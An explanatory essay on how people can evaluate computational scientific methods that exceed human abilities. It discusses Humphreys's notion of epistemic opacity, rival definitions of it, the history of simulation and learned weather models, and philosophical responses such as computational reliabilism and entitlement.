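# How people can evaluate computational scientific methods that exceed human abilities

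## How science came to use methods that people cannot follow

Many sciences now depend on computational methods whose results no person could work out or check by hand. Hurricane forecasting is a recent example. In early October 2026, Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the western Florida Panhandle. Conventional models, which calculate a storm's path from the physics of the atmosphere, had at first pointed further west, towards southeastern Louisiana. A model from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind had pointed to the Panhandle from the start. The US National Hurricane Center has used this model in its official forecasts since 2025. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that specialists rate it the best available for storm tracks, though it predicted the strength of Isaias less well. The same specialists cannot explain why its forecasts are right or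 wrong.

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008) asked how people can "understand and evaluate computationally based scientific methods that transcend our own abilities". He called this problem the anthropocentric predicament ("anthropocentric" means centred on human beings). The methods at issue then were mostly computer simulations, but the same question now arises for machine learning in science, for medical AI, and for mathematical proofs that AI systems find and computers check. People can sometimes evaluate a method to some degree without understanding it. For example, hurricane forecasters can compare the DeepMind model's predicted tracks with the tracks that storms took, even if they don't understand how the model reached its predictions.

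### Simulations and neural networks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that uses step-by-step methods to approximate how a mathematical model behaves. In weather forecasting, the model is a set of equations for how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture change. The equations describe continuous change and nobody has a formula that solves them, so programmers divide the atmosphere into a grid and time into short intervals. The computer uses the state of the air at one moment to calculate the state at every grid point a moment later, then repeats. Agent-based simulations have no governing equations. Researchers give each of many simulated individuals a few rules, and the computer calculates what happens when they all follow them. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, the individuals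 were squares of two colours on a board, each given a preference about its neighbours. Even a mild preference for similar neighbours produced a fully segregated board.

Modern simulations are very large. The supercomputer at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) can do about 30 million billion calculations a second, according to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*. In a history of its modelling work, ECMWF reports that the early version of its system represented fewer than one million values at a single moment of forecast time. A recent version, which runs 51 slightly different forecasts together, represents 452 billion. Someone who checked one of these values a second, without stopping, would need about 14,000 years to check them all.

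Still, people wrote the rules that such a simulation follows, and can state them. A neural network consists of many simple units that pass numbers to one another, and adjustable values called weights determine how much each number counts. People choose the layout of the units and the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that lead from input to output. During training, a program compares the network's output with the right answer, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Any resulting rules exist only as a large collection of numbers.

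ECMWF has run a forecasting model of this type, the AIFS, beside its physics-based simulation since February 2025. According to *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026), the network learned from weather records for 1979 to 2022 to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the present state and the state six hours earlier. For longer forecasts, it uses its own predictions as new input. A ten-day forecast takes about two and a half minutes on a single graphics chip. At the launch, ECMWF (2025) reported that the AIFS beat leading physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, while using about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The AIFS still relies partly on physics, because it starts each forecast from the same estimate of current conditions as the simulation, and that estimate draws partly on an earlier physics-based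 forecast.

An early version of the AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall. It also predicted more rain from convection, the rising of warm air, than rain in total. Training rewarded the network for keeping its errors small, but nothing in its design ruled out impossible values. Moldovan and colleagues added a final layer that turns negative rainfall into zero and makes convective rain a fraction of the total, and the rain forecasts improved by up to 12%. The developers could see that something was wrong because rainfall cannot be negative, but that kind of check would not catch a wrong forecast that is physically plausible.

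### Justification and reliability

This report uses two terms from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. A person's belief is *justified* if they have good grounds for it. A method is *reliable* if it mostly gives correct results in the conditions in which people use it. Someone who had thrown a dart at a map and hit Destin would have been right about Isaias, but without justification and by an unreliable method. People need results from many storms to distinguish the dart's reliability from the DeepMind model's, because both could be right about a single storm.

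Philosophers disagree about how the two notions relate. Some hold that a belief is justified if a reliable method produced it, while others require that the believer also be able to see the reasons for it. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that relying on the AI models makes meteorologists a little uncomfortable, because they like to know why an answer is right. This discomfort need not count against the forecast if a reliable method is enough, but it may be a sign that something is missing if the believer must also see the reasons.

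Simulation had already made scientific results harder to check before machine learning arrived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Eric Winsberg pointed out in 1999 that philosophers of science had mostly asked what justifies a theory. With a simulation, the theory is often settled, but researchers still have to justify the result, which can be wrong because of approximations, programming tricks, hand-tuned values or the hardware itself. Researchers also tend to use simulation where observations are scarce, so they cannot always compare the result with the world. Weather forecasters are unusual in that they can check their predictions against the weather a few days later.

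### From Monte Carlo to machine learning

Before electronic computers, scientists could write down equations that they had no means of using. Morone and Gillis describe an example in *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*. The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson, who served with an ambulance unit in France during the First World War, used a slide rule and a table of logarithms to calculate the change in air pressure at one point over six hours. The work took six weeks, and the answer was badly wrong. He estimated that keeping pace with the weather would take 64,000 human "computers" seated in a round hall.

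The change came out of nuclear weapons research at Los Alamos, where physicists needed to know how neutrons scatter and split nuclei deep inside a bomb's core. The historian of science Peter Galison explains that experiments could not probe the core in enough detail and that theory led to equations nobody could solve. In 1946 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, resting after brain surgery, wondered how often a game of solitaire can be won. A pack of cards has about 8 × 10<sup>67</sup> orderings, too many to work through. Summerscales (2023), in *Hitting the Jackpot*, relates that Ulam thought of dealing a hundred games and counting the wins, and then saw that the same approach might work for neutrons. Metropolis (1987), in *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method*, recalls that this kind of sampling had fallen out of use because the calculations were so long and tedious, and that ENIAC, the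 first electronic computer, removed this obstacle.

The method, which Metropolis named Monte Carlo after the casino town, follows one neutron at a time. The computer draws a starting position and velocity at random, then the distance to the first collision, then the type of collision. If the neutron scatters, the computer draws a new direction and speed. If it splits a nucleus, the computer draws the number of new neutrons and follows each one in turn. The draws must match the known physics. For example, short flights between collisions are more common than long ones, and the frequency falls exponentially with distance. The computer therefore picks a number *x* evenly between 0 and 1 and takes −ln *x* as the distance, measured in average flight lengths. An *x* of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.69, while an *x* of 0.05 gives 3.0, and values that low are rarer. Once the computer has followed enough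 neutrons, its tallies of what happened to them approximate the behaviour of the whole core.

Haigh, Priestley and Rope (2014), in *Los Alamos Bets On ENIAC*, date the first computerised Monte Carlo simulation to April 1948. A person could carry out any one of its steps, and the physicist Enrico Fermi had used much the same technique in Rome in the 1930s with a small mechanical adding machine. ENIAC increased the number of steps that could be carried out. Humphreys places the turning point in the 1940s, when scientists first became able to automate the path from a theory to its applications in ways that made parts of the path inaccessible to people.

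Weather forecasting soon followed. In April 1950 ENIAC produced a one-day forecast that took more than a day to compute. By mid-1955 a US government unit was issuing computer forecasts twice daily. Simulation has since spread to astrophysics, climate science, economics, epidemiology, medicine and many other fields.

Humphreys's 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* gave a philosophical account of this development. According to Thagard's review, the book compares computers to scientific instruments, because they extend what people can calculate much as a telescope extends what people can observe. The comparison makes reliance on computers look less strange, since astronomers have long trusted devices that detect what no eye can see. Humphreys also recognised that a computation may run too fast for anyone to follow in detail, or may have no explicit procedure that links input to output. The second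 possibility describes neural networks fairly well. Thagard's main reservation was that the book gave less weight to explanation than it should have, relative to prediction.

Machine learning has since taken over some of the work that simulations did. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (December 2026) announced an experimental learned model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead and matches the skill of the physics-based system from the second week to the sixth. AI systems have also begun to propose hypotheses, write the code that tests them and find mathematical proofs.

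### Humans away from the centre

Humphreys's broadest claim is that computational science uses methods that "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise", or the pursuit of knowledge. Philosophers from Locke and Kant to the twentieth-century empiricists assumed that people produce, judge and possess knowledge. The empiricists also treated the human senses as the final authority. According to Humphreys, a growing number of sciences now have epistemic authorities that are not human and are superior to people. An epistemic authority is a source whose verdict gives others good reason to believe something. Durán (2019), in *Computer simulations in science and engineering*, interprets the claim as meaning that humans are no longer the ultimate epistemic authority. Humphreys was replying to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who held that simulation raises few if any new philosophical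 problems.

How central people remain to science depends on how much of the work machines do. In Humphreys's *hybrid scenario*, people deal with science that machines carry out at least in part. In the *automated scenario*, machines carry out all of it. Hurricane forecasting is hybrid, because forecasters at the National Hurricane Center blend the output of several models, some learned and some physics-based. Every six hours they issue steady advice that the public can act on, even though the models' predictions may have fluctuated.

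In the hybrid scenario, designers have to put a model into a form that a machine can compute with and a form that a person can read, and these requirements may conflict. In the automated scenario, only the first requirement applies. Humphreys found the automated scenario more interesting but limited the paper to the hybrid one, which he expected to prevail in the near term.

That expectation has held so far, although some stretches of research now run with little human involvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions AI models that suggest a new material or a new way of folding a protein, which researchers can then test by simulation. If nobody looks at what passes between the AI model and the simulation, that stretch is automated, but the project as a whole remains hybrid, and people still have to decide whether to believe the result.

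### Three ways to exceed a person

A method can exceed a person in speed and volume, in the concepts it uses, or in skill at the task. These often occur together, but each makes the method hard to evaluate in a different way.

Computational methods first became hard to follow because of their speed and volume. Humphreys writes that most simulations run so fast and are so complex that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand the process. A person can check any single step, because it is ordinary arithmetic, but cannot check them all. Humphreys considers it a fantasy to say, as the philosopher Manfred Stöckler did, that in principle a simulation contains nothing that people could not work out without computers. A weather model that took a million years to run could not predict the weather, and a check that took that long would be equally useless.

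Extra time may not help people who lack the concepts to understand a result. Humphreys borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of data in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. Physicists already have those concepts, but some agent-based simulations produce large-scale patterns for which researchers must first invent a description. A neural network may be even harder to understand, because training can settle on internal quantities that match no concept in meteorology or any other science. Humphreys mentions this only in a footnote, describing the extent to which people could grasp alien categories as one version of the challenge.

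Skill is separate from both. The computer forecasts of 1955 were calculated far faster than people could manage, but Morone and Gillis note that they were no competition for forecasts made by hand, and they began to show useful skill only around 1958. The AIFS uses a small fraction of the simulation's computing and still beats it on many measures, so the amount of calculation cannot explain its advantage. Once a method is more skilled than the experts, their disagreement with it is weak evidence that it has made a mistake, and they lose the most natural way of checking it. With Isaias, the storm's arrival at the coast settled the question within days. Many scientific results never get such a clear test, or get it only years after people have acted on them.

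Philosophers and scientists have responded to this problem in three main ways: they judge a method by its track record, delegate its evaluation to other computational systems, or make it interpretable, so that people can understand how it produces its results.

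## What it means for a method to be opaque to people

How well these responses work depends on what keeps people from following a method. Humphreys called this obstacle *epistemic opacity*, and philosophers have since argued about what the term should cover. Three examples show where they disagree. The first is a computer adding up a billion billion (10<sup>18</sup>) recorded numbers that follow no pattern. The second is HadCM3, a climate simulation from the British Met Office that joins models of the atmosphere and the ocean. The third is an image classifier, a neural network that names the animal in a photograph.

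### Humphreys's two definitions

Humphreys treats opacity as a relation between a process, a person and a time. He gives a weaker and a stronger definition:

- A process is *epistemically opaque* to X at time t exactly when X does not at that time know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process".
- The process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X exactly when knowing all of those elements is "impossible, given the nature of X".

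A column of twenty figures is opaque to someone who has seen only the total, but not to a clerk who has checked each addition. This opacity is temporary, because the first person can check the column too. The stronger definition leaves out the time because it covers processes that X could never know in full. X need not be human. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that Humphreys thought some computer-based science might remain opaque to people but not to AI systems.

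Humphreys left the phrase "epistemically relevant" fairly open, saying that what counts depends on the kind of process. In his first example, one mathematician may need a certain step of a proof before accepting the theorem, while another finds that step too trivial to matter. His second example is scientific instruments, where philosophers have long disagreed about whether users must know what happens inside an instrument before they can trust its display.

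In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) finds this definition of opacity too vague. If a person's own interests settle what is relevant, a simulation is not opaque to anyone who doesn't care how it works. Whether a simulation is opaque also depends on how large an element is. If each element is a large piece of the simulation, such as the model's state at the end of each decade, there are few elements, a scientist can read them off the output, and the simulation is not opaque. If each element is a single addition, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant.

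Humphreys clearly had small elements in mind, and their number is enormous. An exascale computer carries out about 10<sup>18</sup> operations in one second, enough for the long sum. A year has about 3.16 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so a person who checked one operation a second would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Beisbart cites a figure of about four hours of processor time per simulated month for a low-resolution version of HadCM3. If the processor did a billion operations a second, a person would need about 450,000 years to check one simulated month. The image classifier is much smaller, but a mid-sized network may still need about three billion operations for one photograph, which would take a person about 95 years to check.

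Eight billion people sharing the work could check the long sum in about four years, but none of them would know all the steps. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes how Gaspard de Prony divided the work of calculating mathematical tables during the French Revolution, a method Charles Babbage later took as a model for his calculating engine. Each human computer did a small piece of arithmetic without needing to understand the whole, but a leading mathematician oversaw the process and could in principle check any step. Nobody can oversee an exascale computation in this way.

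### Slowing the computation down

In *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys imagined slowing a computation until a person could in principle look at each step. He wrote that the process "would become epistemically transparent". Creel quotes this passage in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* and argues that speed is not the difficulty. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer happens too fast to watch, yet programmers can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs, the records the program leaves behind. Length is a more serious problem than speed, because at one step a second the long sum would still take 32 billion years.

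Suppose, then, that the person lives as long as necessary and forgets nothing. Memory matters because the definition requires X to know all the elements at the same time. The opacity then vanishes on Humphreys's definitions, provided that the elements are single steps and that checking a step is enough to know it. But such a being does not have the nature of a person, and essential opacity depends on that nature. The thought experiment shows only that no single addition is beyond human powers. Humphreys's later insistence on what is possible in practice counts against reading it as showing that people could ever remove the opacity.

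Creel also doubts that checking the steps would be enough. Someone could trace a program line by line and still not understand how the steps work together or how much each contributed to the result. A trace also covers only one run. HadCM3 might follow a different path through its code if a user entered different starting conditions, and the possible inputs are unlimited. To know how the program would handle them, a person needs something like a map of its parts and their relations, which no collection of traces provides.

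### Access, surveyability and "impossible"

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, keep the form of Humphreys's definitions but replace the vague parts. They treat a computation as an argument that leads from premises to a result. The relevant elements are the steps of this argument, and to know them a person must have access to them and be able to survey them. A person lacks access if the computer discards its intermediate values too quickly or produces more of them than anyone can remember. Even someone with full access may be unable to survey the steps, that is, to go through them and check each against the rules.

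Surveyability is a concept from the philosophy of mathematics. In a 1979 discussion of the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, Thomas Tymoczko used it for proofs that mathematicians can check by hand. Durán and Formanek count a justification as surveyable if it is finite in length and a person can check it in a finite time. Taken literally, this would include the long sum, since 32 billion years is finite. They add that the acceptable amount of time depends on who is checking. Without this addition, the definition would exclude very little that a computer does.

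What a person has to check also depends on what they already know. Durán and Formanek use the example of a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits. Someone who understands the circuit can accept its output without checking its internal workings every time. Someone who understood all the hardware this way could write a machine code program that displays "hello world" and justify every step of its execution.

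It is hard to say where this permission should end. A person who understands the adding circuit, and the few lines of code that repeat the addition, might claim to be justified in accepting the long sum as well. The claim would be reasonable about the program, but it assumes that the machine ran the program without a fault. Creel mentions telescopes carried by balloons, in which cosmic rays can flip stored bits and corrupt the data, an error that understanding the program would not reveal.

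Durán and Formanek then ask what "impossible" means in the definition of essential opacity. In epistemology it usually means logically impossible, or contradictory. A person could check 10<sup>18</sup> additions without contradiction, so on this reading the long sum would not be essentially opaque. A metaphysical reading would need a theory of human nature, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle. A physical reading would depend on which theory of physics one accepts. Durán and Formanek settle for a common-sense reading: a process is essentially opaque if human beings, who have limited time, space and mental powers, cannot justify its relevant elements. Greif similarly reads Humphreys as describing people who have no realistic way to get past their limits.

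On this reading, most processes in computational science are essentially opaque, which seems to imply that nobody is justified in believing the results. Durán and Formanek reject that conclusion because, they argue, a process can be reliable even if nobody can survey it. They call this view computational reliabilism.

Their reconstruction fits the climate simulation better than the image classifier. Someone who checked every step of a HadCM3 run would know that the outcome follows from the model's equations and starting conditions, and physicists have independent reasons for accepting many of those equations. Someone could also spend 95 years checking the classifier's arithmetic and confirm that the label "otter" follows from the photograph and the network's weights, but nobody has independent reasons for accepting those weights. The steps, though all correct, would therefore hardly justify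 believing that the animal is an otter.

### Checking a result and understanding it

Beisbart accepts that Durán and Formanek clarify Humphreys's definition, and thinks they also show how little it covers. Modellers already use the term *verification* for showing that a program solves its equations correctly. They know they can't do this by hand, so they test the program on problems with known solutions. If opacity means only that nobody can check a simulation by hand, calling it opaque adds nothing to what modellers already know.

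Beisbart illustrates what is missing with an imaginary super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of a simulation's computations and has checked them all. She may know that one variable was above 0.8 and two others were each above 0.1 at one step, and that the first variable was above 1 at the next, without grasping that the earlier values are the *reason* for the later one. She also may not be able to tell what would have happened if one of the computations had gone differently. Her knowledge is complete by Humphreys's standard, but Beisbart says she still lacks understanding.

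Beisbart therefore proposes a different definition. A use of a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have built the set-up and applied it for the first time find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose. A method is opaque to the extent that its typical uses are.

One HadCM3 study, for example, predicted that the global average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can *know* without great difficulty why the simulation gave this figure, because they know the starting state and the equations, and verification gives them grounds to think the program solves the equations well enough. To *understand* why, they would also have to be able to work out how the figure would change if, say, the model treated clouds differently, or what change would produce a rise of 0.32 metres instead. Beisbart considers this extremely difficult,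 because nobody can solve the equations with a formula and the simulation has too many steps to work through by hand.

Scientists can change the cloud scheme and run the simulation again, but Beisbart argues that this takes a lot of computing time and that people learn mostly qualitative facts from repeated runs, such as that rainfall increases when another quantity does. At four hours per simulated month, simulating the 110 years from 1990 to 2100 would take 220 days on a single processor.

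However, that answer is weaker for learned models, which are often quick to run. ECMWF's AIFS produces a forecast in minutes, so a forecaster could try hundreds of altered starting conditions in a day. If the time needed to rerun a model were the main barrier to understanding it, the AIFS would be less opaque than the physics-based simulation ECMWF runs alongside it, and few people would describe it that way. The point about qualitative knowledge applies better to these models, because a forecaster might learn from such trials how the AIFS tends to respond to changes, but not why.

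The long sum shows most clearly how Beisbart's definition differs from Humphreys's. Nobody could check the sum, so it is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense. Yet it is easy to understand why the total came out as it did. If one of the numbers had been larger by five, the total would have been larger by five. Humphreys's definition is useful for someone who doubts the total, because they lack a way to check it. Beisbart's is more useful for someone who wants to find the source of an error or apply what they learn from a simulation to the real climate.

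### Degrees of opacity

Under Humphreys's weaker definition, one unknown element is enough to make a process opaque, so the addition of a column of figures is opaque both to a clerk who has skipped one line and to someone who has seen only the total. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity is better understood as a matter of degree, and that Humphreys's wording allows this. The same process may be more opaque to one person than to another, and may become less opaque to someone who studies it for a year. Essential opacity is then the level below which a person with given abilities cannot reduce the opacity of that process.

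People can sometimes get below the minimum by replacing the process with a different one. San Pedro's example is a pendulum of length L that swings at an angle θ from the vertical. Its equation of motion is

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. San Pedro treats this as an equation for a computer to solve numerically, in many small steps. For small swings, sin θ is almost equal to θ, and with that substitution the equation has a simple solution:

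θ(t) = θ<sub>0</sub> cos(√(g/L) t),

where θ<sub>0</sub> is the angle from which the pendulum starts. A student can check each line of the derivation, and no opacity remains.

Humphreys agrees that a formula of this type removes opacity. Replying to Frigg and Reiss, who had suggested otherwise, he argued that discovering new mathematical functions to solve equations that now need a computer would change how a model relates to the world, because the link between the model and its application would no longer be opaque. A formula can do the same for a sum. If the numbers in the long sum had been 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n, anyone could have used the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead of the computer. Nobody would have needed to survey the additions, even though doing so would still have been impossible.

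These replacements have limits. The pendulum formula is wrong about how long a swing takes by about 0.2% when the swing starts at 10 degrees, but by about 15% when it starts at 90 degrees. San Pedro considers the objection that expert knowledge may only move the opacity elsewhere, because the experts' reasons for a simplification can themselves be hard to follow. That seems unlikely for the pendulum, where the error is easy to calculate. The objection is more serious for climate models, which rely on many simplifications whose combined effect nobody can work out on paper. San Pedro also acknowledges that no complete replacement is available for most simulations of complex systems.

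### What learned models add

The image classifier takes the fewest steps of the three examples, and a hundred people could check its arithmetic for one photograph in about a year. Most people would still call it the hardest to understand, so opacity must depend on more than the number of steps.

Alvarado and Humphreys (2017), in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, focus on how a system represents things rather than on the number of steps. In the definition that Beisbart quotes, a representation is transparent if it presents a system's states in a way "open to explicit scrutiny, analysis, interpretation, and understanding by humans", and the rules for moving between states are open in the same way. Otherwise it is *representationally opaque*. HadCM3 does fairly well by this standard because its programmers gave it variables for quantities that climate scientists already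 understood, such as temperature. A number inside the classifier has no such label and may not correspond to anything a zoologist would recognise.

Neural networks also tend to use *distributed representations*, in which a pattern across many units stands for a feature and each unit is part of many patterns. Suppose a network has 20 units, each either on or off. If every unit stood for one feature, the network could represent 20 features, and a person could learn what each unit meant. If each feature were instead a pattern across all the units, there would be 2<sup>20</sup> patterns available, just over a million. Fur might be one pattern and feathers another, with several units on in both, so a person would learn very little from looking at a single unit.

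Greif argues that part of this problem affects every computer model. A computer uses the same few basic operations whatever it is modelling, so an addition inside the climate model HadCM3 has nothing to do with climate by itself. People can connect it with the climate only by interpreting the model's variables and output. Programmers prepare for that interpretation when they write a simulation, but with a learned model, somebody has to find an interpretation after training, and there may not be a good one.

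Representational opacity is only one of the things that make a process hard to understand. Beisbart gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The states and rules are easy to learn, so the game has very little representational opacity, but people still find it very hard to understand why a particular pattern emerges.

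Creel instead asks what people can know about a program. Someone has *functional* transparency if they know which algorithm the program follows, *structural* transparency if they know how the code carries out that algorithm, and *run* transparency if they know what happened on one occasion, on a particular machine with particular data. Each can exist without the others. Noticing an error caused by a cosmic ray, for instance, takes run transparency, because someone could know the algorithm and the code perfectly and still miss it.

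Climate models can lack functional transparency because of kludges, local fixes that make the program work but have no basis in theory. Over the years, these fixes can alter the algorithm that the model follows. The image classifier lacks functional transparency for a different reason. Its developers know the algorithm that trained it, and in a small network they can trace how every unit responds to a photograph. But Creel argues that they don't know why those responses together produce a correct answer or how much each unit contributed.

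Greif summarises a related distinction by the philosopher Florian Boge. *How*-opacity is a lack of insight into how a model operates, and *what*-opacity is a lack of insight into what it represents. Boge considers *what*-opacity a special feature of machine learning. Greif notes that the two are partly independent. Researchers might learn a lot about how the classifier works and still not know which features of otters it had picked up. They might also make sense of its predictions without understanding how it arrived at them.

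Large language models raise all of these difficulties on a larger scale. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) observes that neither users nor engineers can follow the steps that lead to such a model's output in real time, and doubts that they could always do so afterwards. Whether they can follow the steps afterwards matters more, since by Creel's argument nobody can follow even simple programs in real time.

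The definitions give different verdicts on the three examples:

| Type of opacity | Long sum | Climate simulation | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic: some relevant steps unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Essential: people could never know them all | Yes | Yes | Yes for one person, but perhaps not for a team with one photograph |
| Unsurveyable justification | Yes | Yes | Yes for one person, and the steps would not justify the label |
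| Hard to understand why the outcome arose | Hardly | Very | Very |
| Representational | No | Slightly | Very |
| Functional: algorithm unknown | No | Partly, because of kludges | Yes, for the learned algorithm |
| Structural: unclear how the code carries out the algorithm | No | Largely | Less so in a small network |
| Run: events of one run unknown | Depends on the logs | Depends on the logs | Depends on the logs |
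| *What*-opacity: unclear what the model represents | No | Mostly no | Yes |

### Is opacity just bad software engineering?

Julian Newman, whom Durán and Formanek quote, thinks opacity is modellers' own fault, because "well architected software is not epistemically opaque". He argues that if programmers divide a program into modules with clear tasks, they can find and correct errors and add new components in an orderly way. He concludes that people need not regard computers as superior epistemic authorities.

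Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering itself creates opacity. Programmers practise *information hiding*, deliberately keeping the details of one level of a system from people working at another. Someone who writes a climate model in a high-level language does not see how the machine will carry out each command, and could not work efficiently if they did. Creel describes how this can go wrong. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about.

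The reply shows that good engineering does not guarantee transparency, but it does not show that the remaining opacity is essential. Programmers hide details from one another for convenience, and anyone with enough time and skill can look them up. Newman's argument is strongest for climate models, whose makeshift fixes and tangled components come partly from the way people built them. Better practice could make it easier to tell which component caused an error.

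It would help much less with the other two examples. Even if the program for the long sum were ten faultless lines, there would still be 10<sup>18</sup> additions to check. The code that runs the image classifier may also be short, modular and easy to read, but the difficulty is in the weights, which no programmer wrote.

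## The argument that people cannot evaluate such methods

Opacity matters because it seems to undermine justification. If nobody can follow how a climate simulation or an image classifier reached its result, perhaps nobody has good grounds for believing the result. The following argument for that conclusion is a reconstruction and does not come from any one philosopher:

1. Some computational methods have steps or representations that no person can follow.
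2. Relying on a method is justified only if someone can evaluate it.
3. Evaluating a method requires examining its relevant steps, including what they represent.
4. Therefore, relying on these methods is not justified.

Premise 3 mentions representation because of cases like the image classifier, where checking the arithmetic would not reveal what the numbers stood for.

The conclusion is drastic, since it would rule out relying on modern weather forecasts. Humphreys provides much of the support for premise 1 but does not draw this conclusion, because he regards some of these methods as epistemic authorities. Anyone who agrees with him has to reject a premise, or show that the "someone" in premise 2 need not be a person. The main responses do this in different places:

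| Response | What it challenges | What it proposes instead |
|---|---|---|
| Better software engineering | Premise 1 | People could follow these methods if programmers built them well |
| Interpretability | Premise 1 | Researchers can put a system's workings into terms that people can follow |
| Entitlement | Premise 2 | People may rely on some sources without evaluating them, unless they have reason for doubt |
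| Computational reliabilism | Premise 3 | Evidence from outside a method's workings can show that it is reliable |
| Delegated evaluation | The assumption that a person must do the evaluating | Another computational system can examine the steps |

Durán and Formanek look for evidence that a simulation is reliable, so they still expect someone to evaluate it. A more radical reliabilist, who thought reliability was enough even if no one had evidence of it, would reject premise 2 as well.

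### Is the problem new?

If older scientific methods had the same features, the argument would count against them too, and whatever justified relying on them might also justify relying on computers. In *The Philosophy of Simulation*, Frigg and Reiss argue that simulation raises mostly old problems. A researcher who runs a simulation studies a stand-in for the real system, as does one who tests a drug on a small group of patients or puts a model wing in a wind tunnel. Frigg and Reiss add that pencil-and-paper models can also rely on approximations and be hard to check against observations, the features that Winsberg had stressed in simulations.

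Frigg and Reiss divide the question of whether to trust a simulation into two. The first is whether the computer's answer is close enough to the true solution of the equations, which they consider a matter for mathematicians. The second is whether the equations represent the world well enough, which is a question about any model. Their example is a pendulum whose arm has a hinge in the middle. When the hinge is locked, a formula solves the equation of motion, but when it is free to move, only a computer can find the solution, step by step. The symbols for the pendulum's position and momentum mean the same in both cases, so they see no change in how the equations relate to the world.

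Humphreys replies that critics such as Frigg and Reiss ignore the difference between what is possible in principle and in practice. Frigg and Reiss imagine a future computer that calculates every state of a system "in no time at all", and say that nothing would be lost. Humphreys dismisses both this and Stöckler's claim as fantasy. Practical limits also affect the models themselves. Chemists calculating the energy levels of molecules choose their approximations partly according to what their computers can handle. Humphreys compares the issue with economics, where some researchers have replaced perfectly rational agents with more realistic ones. Philosophers, too, have to decide which idealisations of a scientist are acceptable.

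Frigg and Reiss may be right that the questions are old, but the sceptical argument depends on whether people can answer them. Humphreys has the better case here, because Premise 2 requires that someone can evaluate a method, and a check that nobody could carry out gives nobody a reason to believe the result.

Frigg and Reiss also concede that one difficulty is new to modelling. It is a version of the Duhem problem, in which a false prediction drawn from several assumptions does not show which assumption is wrong. If a pencil-and-paper model fails and the algebra is correct, the modelling assumptions must be at fault. If a simulation fails, the fault may lie in the assumptions, the calculation or both. Even when a simulation succeeds, an error in the assumptions may have cancelled out an error in the calculation, and the two may not cancel in new conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy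 adds that modellers sometimes choose their equations so that such errors will cancel. It is then hard, even in theory, to evaluate the assumptions separately from the calculation.

They are even harder to separate for a neural network. Training produces the model and the means of calculating with it together, so there is no independent solution to check the calculation against.

### Relying on experts and instruments

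People constantly rely on other people whose work they cannot check. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that someone can have good reasons to believe a claim if they have good reasons to believe that *others* have good reasons to believe it. Someone in Destin who follows the National Hurricane Center's advice may know nothing about air pressure, but can have good reasons to think that the forecasters do. Hardwig holds that it is sometimes rational for laypeople not to think for themselves, because they are inferior to experts within the experts' field.

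Premise 2 allows for this kind of dependence, because it requires only that *someone* can evaluate the method. The resident relies on the forecasters, who rely partly on the DeepMind model, but the forecasters can vouch only for the model's record. If the resident's trust is justified only when someone along the way knows why this particular forecast is likely to be true, then it is not justified here. But if a good record is enough, the trust is justified and premise 3 is false. Hardwig's principle therefore shows that a user need not be the evaluator, but it does not settle what the evaluator has to know.

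Humphreys accepts that large scientific teams resemble computational science in that no single person understands the whole process, but he argues that the opacity has very different sources. In a team, each part of the work can have a member who understands it, whereas nobody understands most of the individual weights in a large neural network.

Humphreys likened computers to instruments, which is a closer comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ramón Alvarado also regards simulations as instruments, and points out that instruments are refined and calibrated over a long time before people know whether they work. Astronomers can calibrate a telescope by pointing it at objects they already know well. A simulation is harder to calibrate when there are few observations to compare it with.

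### Entitlement to rely on a source

Some philosophers doubt that people must always evaluate a source before relying on it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes Tyler Burge's view that people are "entitled to rely, other things equal" on perception, memory, reasoning and the word of others. For example, someone who remembers locking the front door may reasonably believe it is locked, even without evidence that their memory is accurate. If people had to check every source first, they could never start, because any check would itself use perception, memory or reasoning. The qualification "other things equal" means that a person who has often misremembered locking the door has reason to go back and look.

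Burge applied this idea to computer-assisted proofs in 1998, and other philosophers later extended it to simulations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barberousse and Vorms argued in 2014 that people can rely on a simulation because of a chain of warrants (sources of support for a belief), including entitlements. The chain goes back to the experts who built the simulation, its methods and the mathematics behind it. Beisbart argued in 2017 that people can trust simulations on the assumption that they work, much as people trust their senses or others' testimony.

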